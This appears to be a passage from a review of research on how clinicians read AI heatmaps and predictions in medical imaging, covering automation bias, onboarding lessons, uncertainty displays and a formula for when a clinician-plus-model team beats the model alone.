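In an earlier analysis of this experiment, *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019) reported results for nine of the readers on a slightly larger set of images. On diseased eyes, the readers chose the correct grade out of five 47.5% of the time unaided, 56.9% with predictions and 61.5% with heatmaps, compared with 57.5% for the model alone.

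Heatmaps helped most when the eye had some disease and the model was uncertain, when the photograph was of poor quality, and when readers tended to miss signs of advanced disease, such as scars from laser treatment.

A heatmap may highlight part of a retina even when the retina is healthy. When the model detects almost no sign of disease, the heatmap's values may all be tiny, but software that scales every heatmap to the same colour range will still make the largest of them bright. A reader who takes brightness to mean strong evidence may then mistake a harmless speck for an early lesion.

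That may explain the false alarms, but the experiment didn't test it. The ophthalmologists might have understood the colours but looked harder at eyes with highlighted areas, where they were bound to find a few ambiguous spots. Teaching them how the software scales its colours would help only if they had misunderstood the colours. Leaving the heatmap off when the model finds no disease might help in either case.

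### How prevalence changes the balance

Whether these heatmaps do more good than harm depends on how many patients are healthy. For disease that is at least moderate, Sayres and colleagues report these averages:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| With predictions | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| With predictions and heatmaps | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people with diabetes and 100 have moderate or worse disease. Going by these averages, adding heatmaps to the predictions would lead to about one more detected case and five more false alarms. In a specialist clinic where half of the 1,000 patients have the disease, it would lead to about six more detected cases and three more false alarms. The confidence intervals overlap, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the pattern matches the accuracy results.

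A clinician may not notice this trade-off from experience. An ophthalmologist remembers the laser scar that a heatmap pointed out, but if a false alarm leads only to a referral, the ophthalmologist may never hear that the eye was healthy.

Readers also seem to have still been learning to use the heatmaps during the experiment. Grading time fell in all three conditions, but most sharply with heatmaps. This doesn't necessarily mean they were reading the images better, since people may also speed up because they have begun to ignore the heatmap.

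### Heatmaps that exposed a biased model

The heatmaps in the glioma and retina experiments may not have contained enough information to reveal the model's errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested a case in which errors should have been easier to notice, because the heatmaps highlighted plainly irrelevant evidence.

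The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was the cause. All of them saw the AI's predictions, and half also saw heatmaps.

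Each clinician saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
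|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss that the biased model caused, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2 points. The heatmaps might have helped a fair amount, but even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the loss.

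In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a news article from the researchers' university, Malcom and Smith report that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who saw this had good reason to disregard the prediction, because low bone density is not a sign of pneumonia.

To benefit, however, the clinician would have had to notice that the colours lay over bone, know that they marked what had influenced the prediction, and realise that bone was the wrong evidence. They would then have had to go back to their own diagnosis instead of just becoming slightly less confident in the model's. A clinician who believed that a heatmap shows where the disease is might have been puzzled by the highlighted bones and moved on.

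Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". This seems a fair reading of the results, and the experiment is better evidence of missing calibration than the one on gliomas. But it measured diagnostic accuracy, so we can't tell from it at which step the clinicians went wrong. The heatmap was also a poor way to convey the problem, because it could only colour the bones. A single written sentence could have explained to clinicians that the model was using the bones to estimate age.

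Malcom and Smith note that the US Food and Drug Administration has called for developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. A developer could meet that request with heatmaps like these and still leave clinicians poorly protected from a biased model. The participants saw only three predictions from each model, so they also had very little chance to learn from experience which models to distrust.

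### More detail, worse decisions

More information might help clinicians who can't tell what a heatmap means. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) tested this with 28 clinicians who diagnosed breast cancer with the help of an AI. According to the review, the displays became more detailed, from a confidence score to a map of the tumour's location and then to an enhanced map with confidence information.

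The more detailed explanations made the clinicians less accurate than the simplest AI display did. The clinicians also found these explanations harder to understand, but their trust in the AI did not change significantly. They seem to have noticed that they were struggling without concluding that they should rely on the AI any differently.

Clinicians who misread an explanation may be counting the same evidence twice. Suppose half the patients in a set have cancer and a well-calibrated model gives one of them a 70% probability of having it. A neat map of the tumour comes from the same model and image, so it may add nothing to that figure. If a clinician treats the map as a second, independent piece of evidence as strong as the first, the odds become (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4, or a probability of 84%. Clinicians could make the same mistake with any other display computed from the model.

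The experiment doesn't show that clinicians did worse because they misread the explanations. The additional displays might have given them too much to look at and distracted them from the image, even if they fully understood each display. Or the maps might have highlighted the wrong place.

Other experiments suggest that adding detail doesn't help. In the mammography pilot that found no effect of experience, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. According to the review, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical attributes made them less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed those explanations by hand, so the experiment is better evidence of how radiologists respond to a heatmap than of how any real model's heatmaps perform. Natali and colleagues (2023) used maps from a model and found that adding them to the predictions didn't further improve the accuracy of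 16 orthopaedists.

### When the model knows more than the reader

Clinicians need to know what the right evidence is to judge whether a heatmap highlights it. In the glioma experiment, for example, only six of the 31 surgeons who read one scan recognised the tumour as a glioblastoma unaided. The model classified it correctly, but the surgeons gave its heatmap an average rating of 3.9, the second lowest of all. After seeing the prediction and the heatmap, 18 of the 31 were still wrong.

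These surgeons may have found the heatmap implausible because they had misjudged the tumour. An expert can treat an odd heatmap as a reason to doubt the model, but a clinician who is less accurate than the model can't tell whether the heatmap looks odd because the model is wrong or because they are. The optometrists in the glaucoma study were in a similar position, since they would have done better by copying the AI.

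Medical Xpress (2019) reports that in the retina experiment, unaided general ophthalmologists were significantly less accurate than the model, and with assistance they matched it but did no better. Unaided retina specialists were about as accurate as the model, and with assistance they began to exceed it. One would expect this difference from Chen and colleagues' theorems, because the specialists had more knowledge of their own to add.

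These results are for assistance in general, so the heatmaps may have contributed little to the specialists' gain. The specialists may have recognised wrong predictions from the image itself, like the experienced clinicians in the study by Wysocki and colleagues. Experience in a specialty is therefore a poor substitute for a direct test of whether someone can read an explanation.

### Similar cases and opposing evidence

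Both of the positive safety results in the review come from Cabitza and colleagues, who designed displays to make clinicians think harder. In one experiment, 16 readers saw similar cases instead of a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, specialists benefited in particular, and the readers did not become complacent. In the other, 10 readers saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. They were more accurate and had better-calibrated trust than with a standard display of a single prediction.

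The gain of about two percentage points is modest, and both groups were small. But these displays may be harder to misread than a heatmap. Similar cases can come with known diagnoses, like the archived moles with their biopsy results, and clinicians can use these with ordinary medical knowledge. Displays that show the evidence against a diagnosis include what Grad-CAM discards, so clinicians don't have to know that it would otherwise be missing.

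The largest experiment on example-based explanations provides less evidence about safety. Mertes and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 118 people to see either counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heatmap. The counterfactual images produced better results for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and people can be satisfied with an explanation and still accept a wrong prediction.

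Clinicians have also responded well to explanations that use their own vocabulary. Bashir and colleagues (2025) tested a model for fetal ultrasound scans with 46 clinicians in six hospitals. The model's explanations referred to anatomical landmarks and image quality, and the clinicians judged them useful in about three-quarters of cases. Like the heatmap ratings, these ratings don't show that clinicians would notice when the model was wrong.

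### A poor explanation or a poor reading?

Sometimes the fault is clearly in the explanation. In a study by Gulum and colleagues (2024), ten radiologists gave heatmaps of prostate MRI scans poor ratings, mainly because the heatmaps marked the wrong places. Training could at most have taught the radiologists to ignore them. For the same task, Hamm and colleagues (2023) gave seven radiologists an interactive model whose explanations used clinical concepts, and found improvements in understanding, trust and scoring accuracy.

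The two studies used different designs, so the kind of explanation may not be the only reason their results differed. A better result with a different explanation also doesn't prove that the original heatmaps were useless, because clinicians may just find it easier to learn to read a statement about a lesion's shape than a patch of colour.

An experiment could separate the two problems by varying the readers' practice and the heatmaps they see. Some clinicians would first practise with heatmaps from cases with known diagnoses, and others would spend the same time practising without heatmaps. Both groups would then read new images, some with the model's real heatmap and some with an uninformative one, such as the heatmap from another patient. All the clinicians would see the same predictions.

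If the trained clinicians did better with the real heatmaps than with the uninformative ones, but the untrained clinicians did not, the heatmaps must have contained useful information that clinicians had to learn to read. If neither group did better with the real heatmaps, either the heatmaps or the training was probably inadequate. If both groups did equally well with either kind, comparing them with clinicians who saw no heatmap would show whether seeing any heatmap made them look more carefully.

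None of the experiments on gliomas, retinas or respiratory failure varied both the training and the heatmap in this way. Jabbour and colleagues came closest, because they built an error into the model and showed clinicians heatmaps that exposed it. Repeating their experiment with clinicians who had been taught what highlighted bones imply would show how much of the 11-point loss such training could recover.

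## How clinicians become calibrated

Few of the clinicians who overlooked a model's mistakes in these experiments had practised with the model first. They might have done better with more practice, lessons on where the model fails, or extra information beside each prediction. Researchers have tried all of these, with mixed results.

### Learning to read CT scans with an AI program

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, taught 576 medical trainees in China to tell cancerous lung nodules from benign ones on CT scans. Every trainee had a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. In some workshops, each case came with an AI program's output: an outline of the nodule, the probability of cancer, and measurements such as the nodule's volume. The trainees then judged 30 new scans and rated their confidence in each diagnosis. The program was right on 25 of the 30.

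In the first experiment, 336 trainees had the AI in the workshop, in the test, in both or in neither.

| AI in workshop | AI in test | Accuracy | Gap between average confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% | 13.6 points |
| Yes | No | 71.0% | 10.2 points |
| No | Yes | 75.5% | 7.6 points |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% | 6.2 points |

Trainees who had the AI only in the workshop did better unaided than those who never had it, so they had learned something about lung nodules. The last column shows the gap between trainees' confidence and their accuracy, which measures calibration to their own diagnoses, not to the program's. More accurate diagnoses can shrink this gap even if trainees get no better at judging themselves. The AI workshop raised unaided accuracy by 3.2 points and narrowed the gap by 3.4, so if most trainees were overconfident, their better diagnoses would explain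 nearly all of the narrowing.

The trainees' overrides are more informative about their calibration to the predictions. Trainees who had the AI only in the test overrode 66.7% of its wrong predictions and 22.8% of its right ones. Those who also had it in the workshop overrode 65.5% and 15.5%, respectively. This second group caught no more errors, and its *d*′ was higher (1.4 compared with 1.2) only because it accepted more right predictions.

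He and colleagues report a more favourable result when they count the program as predicting cancer only if it gives a probability of 95% or more: the AI workshop then made trainees more likely to override wrong predictions. But the stricter cut-off raises the number of "wrong" predictions from five to 13, and at least eight of the 13 must be cancers to which the program gave a probability between 50% and 95%. A trainee who saw "80%" and diagnosed cancer was following the program, but under this cut-off the diagnosis counts as an override.

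Trainees who first used the AI during the test missed more cancers than those who worked unaided throughout (sensitivity 70.6% versus 78.9%), but they raised fewer false alarms. Sensitivity was about 83% among those who had also used the AI before the test. This is a good reason to let clinicians see a program's output on worked examples before they use it on patients.

In the second experiment, one group of trainees had the AI for the first 15 scans but not for the last 15. On the last 15, they were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for trainees who never had the AI, and the gap between their confidence and accuracy was 6.6 points instead of 9.3. Another group had a workshop that showed only the nodule's position and the probability of cancer. Their accuracy without AI rose to 82.4%, but their gap was 9.6 points, no better than that of trainees who never had the AI.

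Trainees who learn from the same program may also make the same mistakes. In the first experiment, trainees who had the AI only in the workshop were right 71.0% of the time individually, and majority votes among three of them were right 73.3% of the time. The votes would have been right 79.7% of the time if the trainees' errors had been independent, so a second opinion from a colleague who learned from the same source helps less than an independent one.

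### How many cases it takes

Clinicians can learn how often a program is wrong most directly by practicing on cases with confirmed diagnoses, but an accurate program makes few errors to learn from. A program that is wrong 5% of the time will make an average of three errors in 60 cases, and has about a 5% chance of making none. A clinician who sees exactly three errors in 60 cases can conclude only that the error rate is probably between 2% and 14%. Estimating the rate to within two percentage points would take about 460 cases.

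The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues opened with ten correct predictions in a row. Clinicians can learn even less from a run like that, because a program that is wrong 10% of the time will get ten in a row right 35% of the time.

Radiologists take longer to learn where a program's errors occur than to notice that it makes them. Suppose a pneumothorax program is wrong on 15% of bedside X-rays and 2.5% of standard ones, and a fifth of all X-rays are bedside ones, so its overall error rate is 5%. In 60 X-rays, a radiologist will see about two errors on bedside X-rays and one on standard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The radiologist would need roughly 200 X-rays to have a good chance of detecting the difference in error rates, and would have to keep count.

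These numbers count only cases whose true diagnosis the radiologist eventually learns. If that happens for one X-ray in five, it will take 300 X-rays to get 60 such cases. The cases with follow-up may also be atypical, since a patient whose small pneumothorax healed by itself may never come back.

A teacher can speed up calibration by assembling a practice set in which half the predictions are wrong. Sixty cases would then include 30 errors, enough to show which kinds of cases the program tends to get wrong. The program fails more often in this set than in practice, so the teacher must state the real error rate separately.

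### Lessons on where a model fails

Onboarding is the instruction and practice people receive before they start using a model. The pathologists who tried the prostate cancer assistant wanted onboarding to cover the model's strengths and weaknesses, among other things. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents a way to teach these from examples. Its experiments used questions about short passages of text, not medical images.

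In each lesson, the learner first answered a question or let the AI answer it. The software then showed the right answer, the AI's answer, and whether the learner or the AI was the better choice. Next, it showed two related examples and words typical of similar questions, to indicate how far the lesson applied. Finally, the learner wrote a rule in their own words.

The researchers simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others, so the correct rules were as simple as "good at music" or "bad at soccer". Even so, only 25 of 50 online workers wrote accurate rules after nine lessons. Those 25 scored 62.8 out of 100 on the test and the other 25 scored 53.5, but the people who wrote accurate rules may have been more careful in general. All 50 averaged 58.2, almost the same as the 57.6 of an untaught group. The untaught group had the advantage of seeing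 the AI's answers during the test, so this comparison probably understates the benefit of the lessons.

Since half the learners could not work out the rules for themselves, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, had software write them. It works as follows:

1. The researchers record how people perform a task alone and when they choose to rely on the AI.
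2. An algorithm finds groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little.
3. A language model describes each group in words, then revises the description after seeing cases that fit it but lie outside the group, and cases inside the group that don't fit.
4. Learners practise the task, then read a one-page "human-AI card" with the model's inputs, training data and accuracy on various kinds of cases.
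5. In each lesson, learners judge an example, find out whether they and the AI were right, and see the description of its group and advice on whether to use the AI there. They repeat the lessons they got wrong.

In the main test, people judged whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. People working alone were right 78.5% of the time, and the AI was right 79.0% of the time. People who had the AI but no lessons scored 77.2%. Those who had also taken the lessons scored 82.6%, a significant improvement that put them above both the AI and people working alone. People who took a simpler version of the lessons, with feedback on examples but no descriptions, scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than with no lessons. Showing the advice again during the test didn't help either.

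The lessons had no effect on a second task, in which people answered multiple-choice questions with help from the language model GPT-3.5. They scored 75.0% without the lessons and 74.4% with them. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's written explanations often already indicated uncertainty, and that the AI was so much more accurate than the people (72.9% compared with 52.8%) that the lessons could add little.

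The card for the road photographs gave the AI's accuracy as 62% on photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% on those with none, but anyone who knew which figure applied to a photograph would already have the answer. The same problem would arise in medicine. A radiologist who is told that a program often misses small pneumothoraces has an accurate description of its errors but still doesn't know which negative results to double-check. Being told that the program is less reliable on bedside X-rays would help, because the radiologist can recognise a bedside X-ray without knowing the diagnosis.

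### Why the lessons sometimes failed

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had not helped with GPT-3.5. They propose two measures of whether a group of cases is worth a lesson:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = errors in the group / right predictions in the group

On 1,000 X-rays, the pneumothorax program above makes 50 errors, 30 of them on the 200 bedside X-rays. A lesson about bedside X-rays would have a coverage of 60% and an error ratio of 30/170, or 0.18. Stringham and colleagues mostly look for ratios of at least 0.5, but they note that a lower one may justify a warning in medicine. A warning would be justified here because a radiologist who double-checked the bedside X-rays, a fifth of the total, would re-examine 60% of the errors.

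The researchers found groups above their threshold in GPT-3.5's answers, so there was something to teach. The automatic search for such groups was the weak point. The researchers rated how well several methods described the known groups on a scale from 1 to 5, and the 2023 method never averaged more than 3.25.

They also changed the test from scoring final answers to asking 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, before and after the lessons. This comes closer to measuring calibration to predictions, because someone may rightly distrust the AI on a question that they can't answer themselves. Eighteen of the 20 people improved, but there was no comparison group and everyone judged the same questions twice.

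The lessons also made some judgements worse. On questions about moral scenarios, the share of correct judgements about the AI fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because participants applied a lesson to questions it did not fit. A radiologist who has learned that a program mistakes skin folds for pneumothorax could make a similar error by dismissing a real pneumothorax that looks like a fold.

### Accuracy figures and stated limitations

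Giving clinicians a figure for an AI's performance is much easier than giving them a course of lessons, but the choice of figure matters. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study in which 272 participants received information about an AI's performance in one of five ways. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but information about its performance on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong.

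This is to be expected, because an overall figure doesn't help a radiologist choose which predictions to double-check. If the display shows that the program was right on 30 of the 50 most similar earlier X-rays, the radiologist has a reason to double-check the current one. But the figure is only as reliable as the software's measure of similarity, and 50 cases is a small enough sample that 30 out of 50 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 46% to 72%.

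The participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the AI any better. Gurney and colleagues take this as a sign that calibration develops through exposure rather than explanation. But participants may have learned nothing lasting and just used the figure they were shown. If so, their decisions would get worse again once it was removed.

General warnings seem to do little. Ventura and colleagues gave their 418 lay participants one of five introductions to the skin-lesion model. The most cautious one showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. Compared with an introduction without examples, it had a small effect on people's ratings of individual predictions, and the effect depended on the measure. Whether the examples showed the model at its best or its worst made no difference.

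Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases each person judged. This is not surprising, because participants never saw the true diagnoses and so could not check the model's predictions.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people see matter more than what they read beforehand. Which set of 15 cases people saw explained about a third of the variation in how well their ratings of individual predictions matched the model's performance, while the introduction they read explained about 3%. But this doesn't show that people learned from the cases, because someone who rates every prediction at 70 will look well calibrated on a set where the model is right 70% of the time and badly calibrated on a set where it is right half the time. The sets explained less than 7% of the variation in the ratings themselves, so most of the difference in calibration probably came from the model's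 performance on each set rather than from anything people noticed.

### A warning about boxes on the retina

A specific warning might work better than a general one. Djoumessi and colleagues told the six ophthalmologists in their study that some boxes might contain healthy tissue, because the model also draws boxes on healthy eyes that it has wrongly classified as diseased.

The ophthalmologists were right 61.1% of the time unaided, 75.8% with the predictions and 78.6% with the boxes added. On healthy eyes, their accuracy was 84.2% with the predictions and 81.7% with the boxes added, which was not a significant drop. In the experiment by Sayres and colleagues, heatmaps made readers less accurate on healthy eyes, so the warning may have helped here. The boxes also cut the average reading time from 15.9 seconds to 11.7.

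When the model was wrong, neither the predictions nor the boxes had a detectable effect on accuracy. This is better than the sharp falls in the mammography experiments, but each reader saw only 15 wrong predictions in each condition, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. The readers were faster with the boxes on these cases, which suggests the boxes did not prompt them to look more carefully.

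The experiment can't show how much the warning contributed, because all six readers received it. Three of them had also co-written the study and helped mark the lesions used to evaluate the boxes, so they knew far more about the model than an ordinary user.

The warning may not have described the main problem. Djoumessi and colleagues showed two clinicians images of 30 healthy eyes that the model had confidently called diseased. The boxes typically contained real abnormalities, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, but these were too few or too mild for a diagnosis. A reader who had learned to dismiss boxes containing healthy tissue would still have accepted these boxes. It would have been more useful to warn readers that a box can mark a real abnormality in an eye that doesn't meet the criteria for the disease.

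### Displays that make the reader compare

Some designers try to change how clinicians use a prediction without first teaching them about the model. Cabitza and colleagues call their display "judicial" because it presents the evidence for and against a diagnosis, which the clinician has to weigh as a judge would. They use "frictional" for designs that deliberately slow the clinician down, for example by asking for a diagnosis before revealing the prediction.

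Retrieving similar cases can serve the same purpose. In a design called two-factor retrieval, the software shows earlier images with the diagnosis it predicts, and the clinician decides whether they resemble the patient's image. The software must find suitable images and the clinician must recognise the match, so a mistake by either can be noticed. However, a clinician who is shown only X-rays with a pneumothorax may see some resemblance in any patient's X-ray. Adding similar-looking X-rays without a pneumothorax would make the comparison fairer.

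A display of similar cases could also teach clinicians about the model if it showed the model's prediction for each one. A dermatologist who saw that the model had called three of five similar moles malignant when the biopsies were benign would have much the same information as the participants who did best in the study by Gurney and colleagues.

Another approach is to explain how the model's answer differs from the one a person would probably give. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compares this with the usual "unilateral" explanation, which gives only the reasons for the AI's choice. For a brain tumour that many surgeons would mistake for a lower-grade glioma, a contrastive explanation would point out the features that distinguish the two. The paper cites earlier work in which recommendations with ordinary explanations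 did not improve people's own decision-making ability. The paper's own example is recommending exercise, so it is unclear whether the method would teach anyone to read scans.

These displays mainly improve the decision at hand. A reader who weighs both sides of every case may catch more errors and still not know how often the model is wrong. The displays also take time, and busy clinicians may start to click through the extra steps.

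### Showing uncertainty case by case

Software can also estimate how uncertain each prediction is and display the result. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, do this by having a second network rebuild the image from the features that the model uses for its prediction. Parts that come out badly are probably unlike the training images, so the prediction is less reliable. If *x*ⱼ is the original value of pixel *j*, *x̂*ⱼ the rebuilt value and *ω*ⱼ the pixel's share of influence on the prediction, then

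uncertainty = Σⱼ *ω*ⱼ |*x*ⱼ − *x̂*ⱼ|

The total is a score for the whole image, and the separate terms form a map of where the uncertainty comes from.

Five medical experts tried this on nine images of blood cells. They first saw the prediction and the uncertainty score. The model was wrong on six of the images, and the experts agreed with it in 12 of their 30 responses to those images. The score did not prevent all mistakes, and we can't tell whether it prevented any because there was no condition without it.

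The experts then saw the map. It tended to raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty, as it should. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. In four responses, an expert became more confident in a wrong prediction because the map highlighted the same features the expert had doubts about. They seem to have taken this agreement about what was doubtful as a reason to trust the prediction.

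A simpler display sorts the predictions into categories. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammography system presented at the 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. The system places each mammogram in a "rule-in" zone, where a positive prediction is reliable; a "rule-out" zone, where a negative prediction is reliable; or an uncertain zone, where radiologists should rely on their own assessment.

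Sensitivity was 95% with this system (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without assistance. The share of negative results that were correct was 94.6%, 71.1% and 66.4%, respectively. Specificity and overall ability to separate cancers from healthy cases did not differ significantly.

The last percentage means that a third of the mammograms that unassisted readers called negative showed cancer. The researchers must therefore have used a set with a far higher proportion of cancers than in screening, where almost all negatives are right even without assistance. Hall also doesn't report how many mammograms fell into the uncertain zone. If most did, the system would rarely give advice.

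A radiologist who knows what the three zones mean can rely on the AI selectively without having learned which cases it gets wrong. But the radiologist then depends on the zones being right, and a cancer that the system wrongly places in the rule-out zone may be even harder to catch than an ordinary false negative.

### When the model or the patients change

A clinician's knowledge of a model can become out of date. Mozannar and colleagues (2021) point out that whenever an AI changes, its user's understanding of when to rely on it has to change too. The published accuracy may not show that this is necessary.

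Suppose a new version of the pneumothorax program is wrong on 2.5% of bedside X-rays and 5.6% of standard ones. Its overall error rate is still 5%, or 50 errors in 1,000 X-rays. A radiologist who has learned to double-check bedside X-rays would have re-examined 30 of the old version's 50 errors, but would re-examine only 5 of the new version's.

Two versions of a model can differ this much. Stringham and colleagues compared language models on the same set of school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 had an error ratio above 0.5 on five types of problem, while the newer GPT-4o did on one. Anyone following the lessons for GPT-3.5 would have avoided GPT-4o on problems it usually got right.

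A change of patients can have a similar effect. If the hospital opens a new intensive care unit and the share of bedside X-rays rises from 20% to 60%, the old version's error rate will double from 5% to 10%. To adjust, a radiologist needs to know the separate error rates for bedside and standard X-rays, not just the 5% average. Even the separate rates may stop being accurate if the new patients are sicker or the disease is more common among them.

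Individual clinicians will often not notice such a change. If the error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, a clinician's next 60 cases will contain six errors on average instead of three, but about one clinician in seven will still see three or fewer. A department of 20 radiologists that pooled 60 cases each would expect 120 errors instead of 60, which is easy to notice. It therefore makes sense for hospitals to track a program's errors centrally, tell clinicians what has changed after an update, and repeat the relevant lessons.

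### Experienced clinicians and lasting effects

Most of this evidence comes from people with little or no clinical experience. Novices have more to learn about the images themselves, so a workshop that helps them may help a specialist less. But specialists can more easily recognise a wrong prediction, so they may learn more from each error they see.

*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) reports that AI support improved radiologists' calibration and strengthened the link between their experience, confidence and accuracy. Like most of the measurements by He and colleagues, this concerns how well the radiologists judged their own answers. They had the AI's help when their calibration was measured, so the result doesn't show that they would remain better calibrated without it.

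The experiments were short, too. Ventura's participants spent about 34 minutes on the study, and He's trainees went without the AI for only 15 scans. Over months of routine work, clinicians may forget what they learned about a program, or a long series of correct predictions may gradually make them less careful. A hospital could test this by measuring how often its radiologists override right and wrong predictions before training, just after it and six months later, using new cases each time.

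## Whether assistance can help without calibration

Few hospitals could retrain their radiologists after every update, so it matters whether clinicians need to be calibrated for a program to be worth having. That depends on what "useful" means. Assistance can be useful in at least three senses:

- the clinician with the program does better than the clinician alone;
- the clinician with the program does better than the program alone;
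- the clinician catches the program's mistakes, so patients are reasonably safe when it fails.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the first comparison is the one that matters for clinical practice. That makes sense when a physician has to make the diagnosis anyway. But a physician could also pass this test by copying every prediction of a program more accurate than they are, without catching any of its errors.

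### A formula for team accuracy

Take a yes-or-no question that the model answers correctly in a share *a* of cases. The clinician ends up right by accepting a right prediction or overriding a wrong one. Since she accepts 1 − *m* of the right predictions and overrides *h* of the wrong ones,

team accuracy = *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

If the clinician copies the model every time, *h* and *m* are both zero and the team's accuracy equals the model's, *a*. A physician who is right 75% of the time therefore gains ten percentage points by always deferring to a model that is right 85% of the time.

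To beat the model, the clinician has to correct more wrong predictions than she spoils right ones. That means (1 − *a*)*h* > *am*, or

*h*/*m* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the model is correct. If a radiologist catches 60% of a model's errors and overrides 10% of its correct predictions, her *h*/*m* is 6.

| Model's accuracy | *h*/*m* needed to beat it | Accuracy of radiologist with model |
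|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 82.5% |
| 85% | 5.7 | 85.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 87.0% |
| 95% | 19 | 88.5% |

On 1,000 X-rays, the radiologist would correct 90 of the 85%-accurate model's errors and spoil 85 of its right answers. With the 95%-accurate model, she would correct 30 errors and spoil 95 right answers. Her final readings would therefore be more accurate than the first model alone but less accurate than the second alone. If she is right 80% of the time unaided, both models help her, and she catches the same share of each model's errors.

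### Overriding a better model less often

The radiologist could still beat the 95% model by overriding it only when she is very sure. Her *d*′ is about 1.5. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, she would be most accurate with the 85% model if she caught 36% of its errors and overrode 3% of its correct predictions, which gives an accuracy of 87.9%. With the 95% model, the best rates are about 12% and 0.4%, which give an accuracy of 95.3%.

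Beating the model does require some calibration, because she has to know roughly how accurate it is to choose the right policy. But with the 95% model, she would beat it by only 0.3 points and would catch about 6 of its 50 errors instead of 30. Her most accurate policy therefore protects patients less when the model is wrong. To be accurate and also catch more of the errors, she would have to get better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. With a *d*′ of 3, for example, her most accurate policy would catch 70% of the errors.

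### When mistakes have unequal costs

The formula treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. The pneumothorax program in the earlier example has 90% sensitivity and specificity. For 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a pneumothorax, it gives 820 negative results, ten of them wrong. If the radiologist's 60% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate also apply to the patients with negative results, she will find six of the missed pneumothoraces and order unnecessary CT scans for 81 other patients.

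This lowers the team's accuracy. But if missing a pneumothorax is as bad as 20 unnecessary scans, finding those six makes up for 120 unnecessary scans, and her overrides do more good than harm. In general, if a missed disease is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, the required *h*/*m* for negative results falls by a factor of *k*, here from 81 to about 4.

Plain accuracy can be misleading in cancer screening. According to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so a program that called every mammogram healthy would be right more than 99% of the time while missing every cancer. By the formula, a radiologist would need an *h*/*m* above 99 to improve on this program.

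The table also holds *h* and *m* constant, which is unrealistic. A better model may no longer make the obvious mistakes that a radiologist catches, so *h* would fall. The radiologist may also trust it more and override it less, which would lower both rates. The formula is exact for any set of yes-or-no cases, but nobody can use the rates from one model to forecast a team's accuracy with another.

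### How accurate the models of late 2026 are

The required *h*/*m* rises steeply as models improve, but the accuracy of current models varies a good deal by task. *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled eight studies that tested AI and clinicians on the same patients. The AI had a sensitivity and specificity of 88%, compared with 77% and 80% for the clinicians. Because its sensitivity and specificity are equal, the AI is right 88% of the time at any prevalence, and a clinician using it needs an *h*/*m* above 7.3 to beat it. Our radiologist's rates would give an accuracy of 86.4%, which is better than those clinicians alone and slightly worse than the AI alone.

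In prostate MRI, the gap seems smaller. Hall (2026), in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*, reports that a model called PI-CAI-2B had an AUC of 84% to 89% in three groups of patients. The researchers concluded that it was comparable to standard radiology readings. (An AUC is not an accuracy, so it can't stand in for *a* in the formula.)

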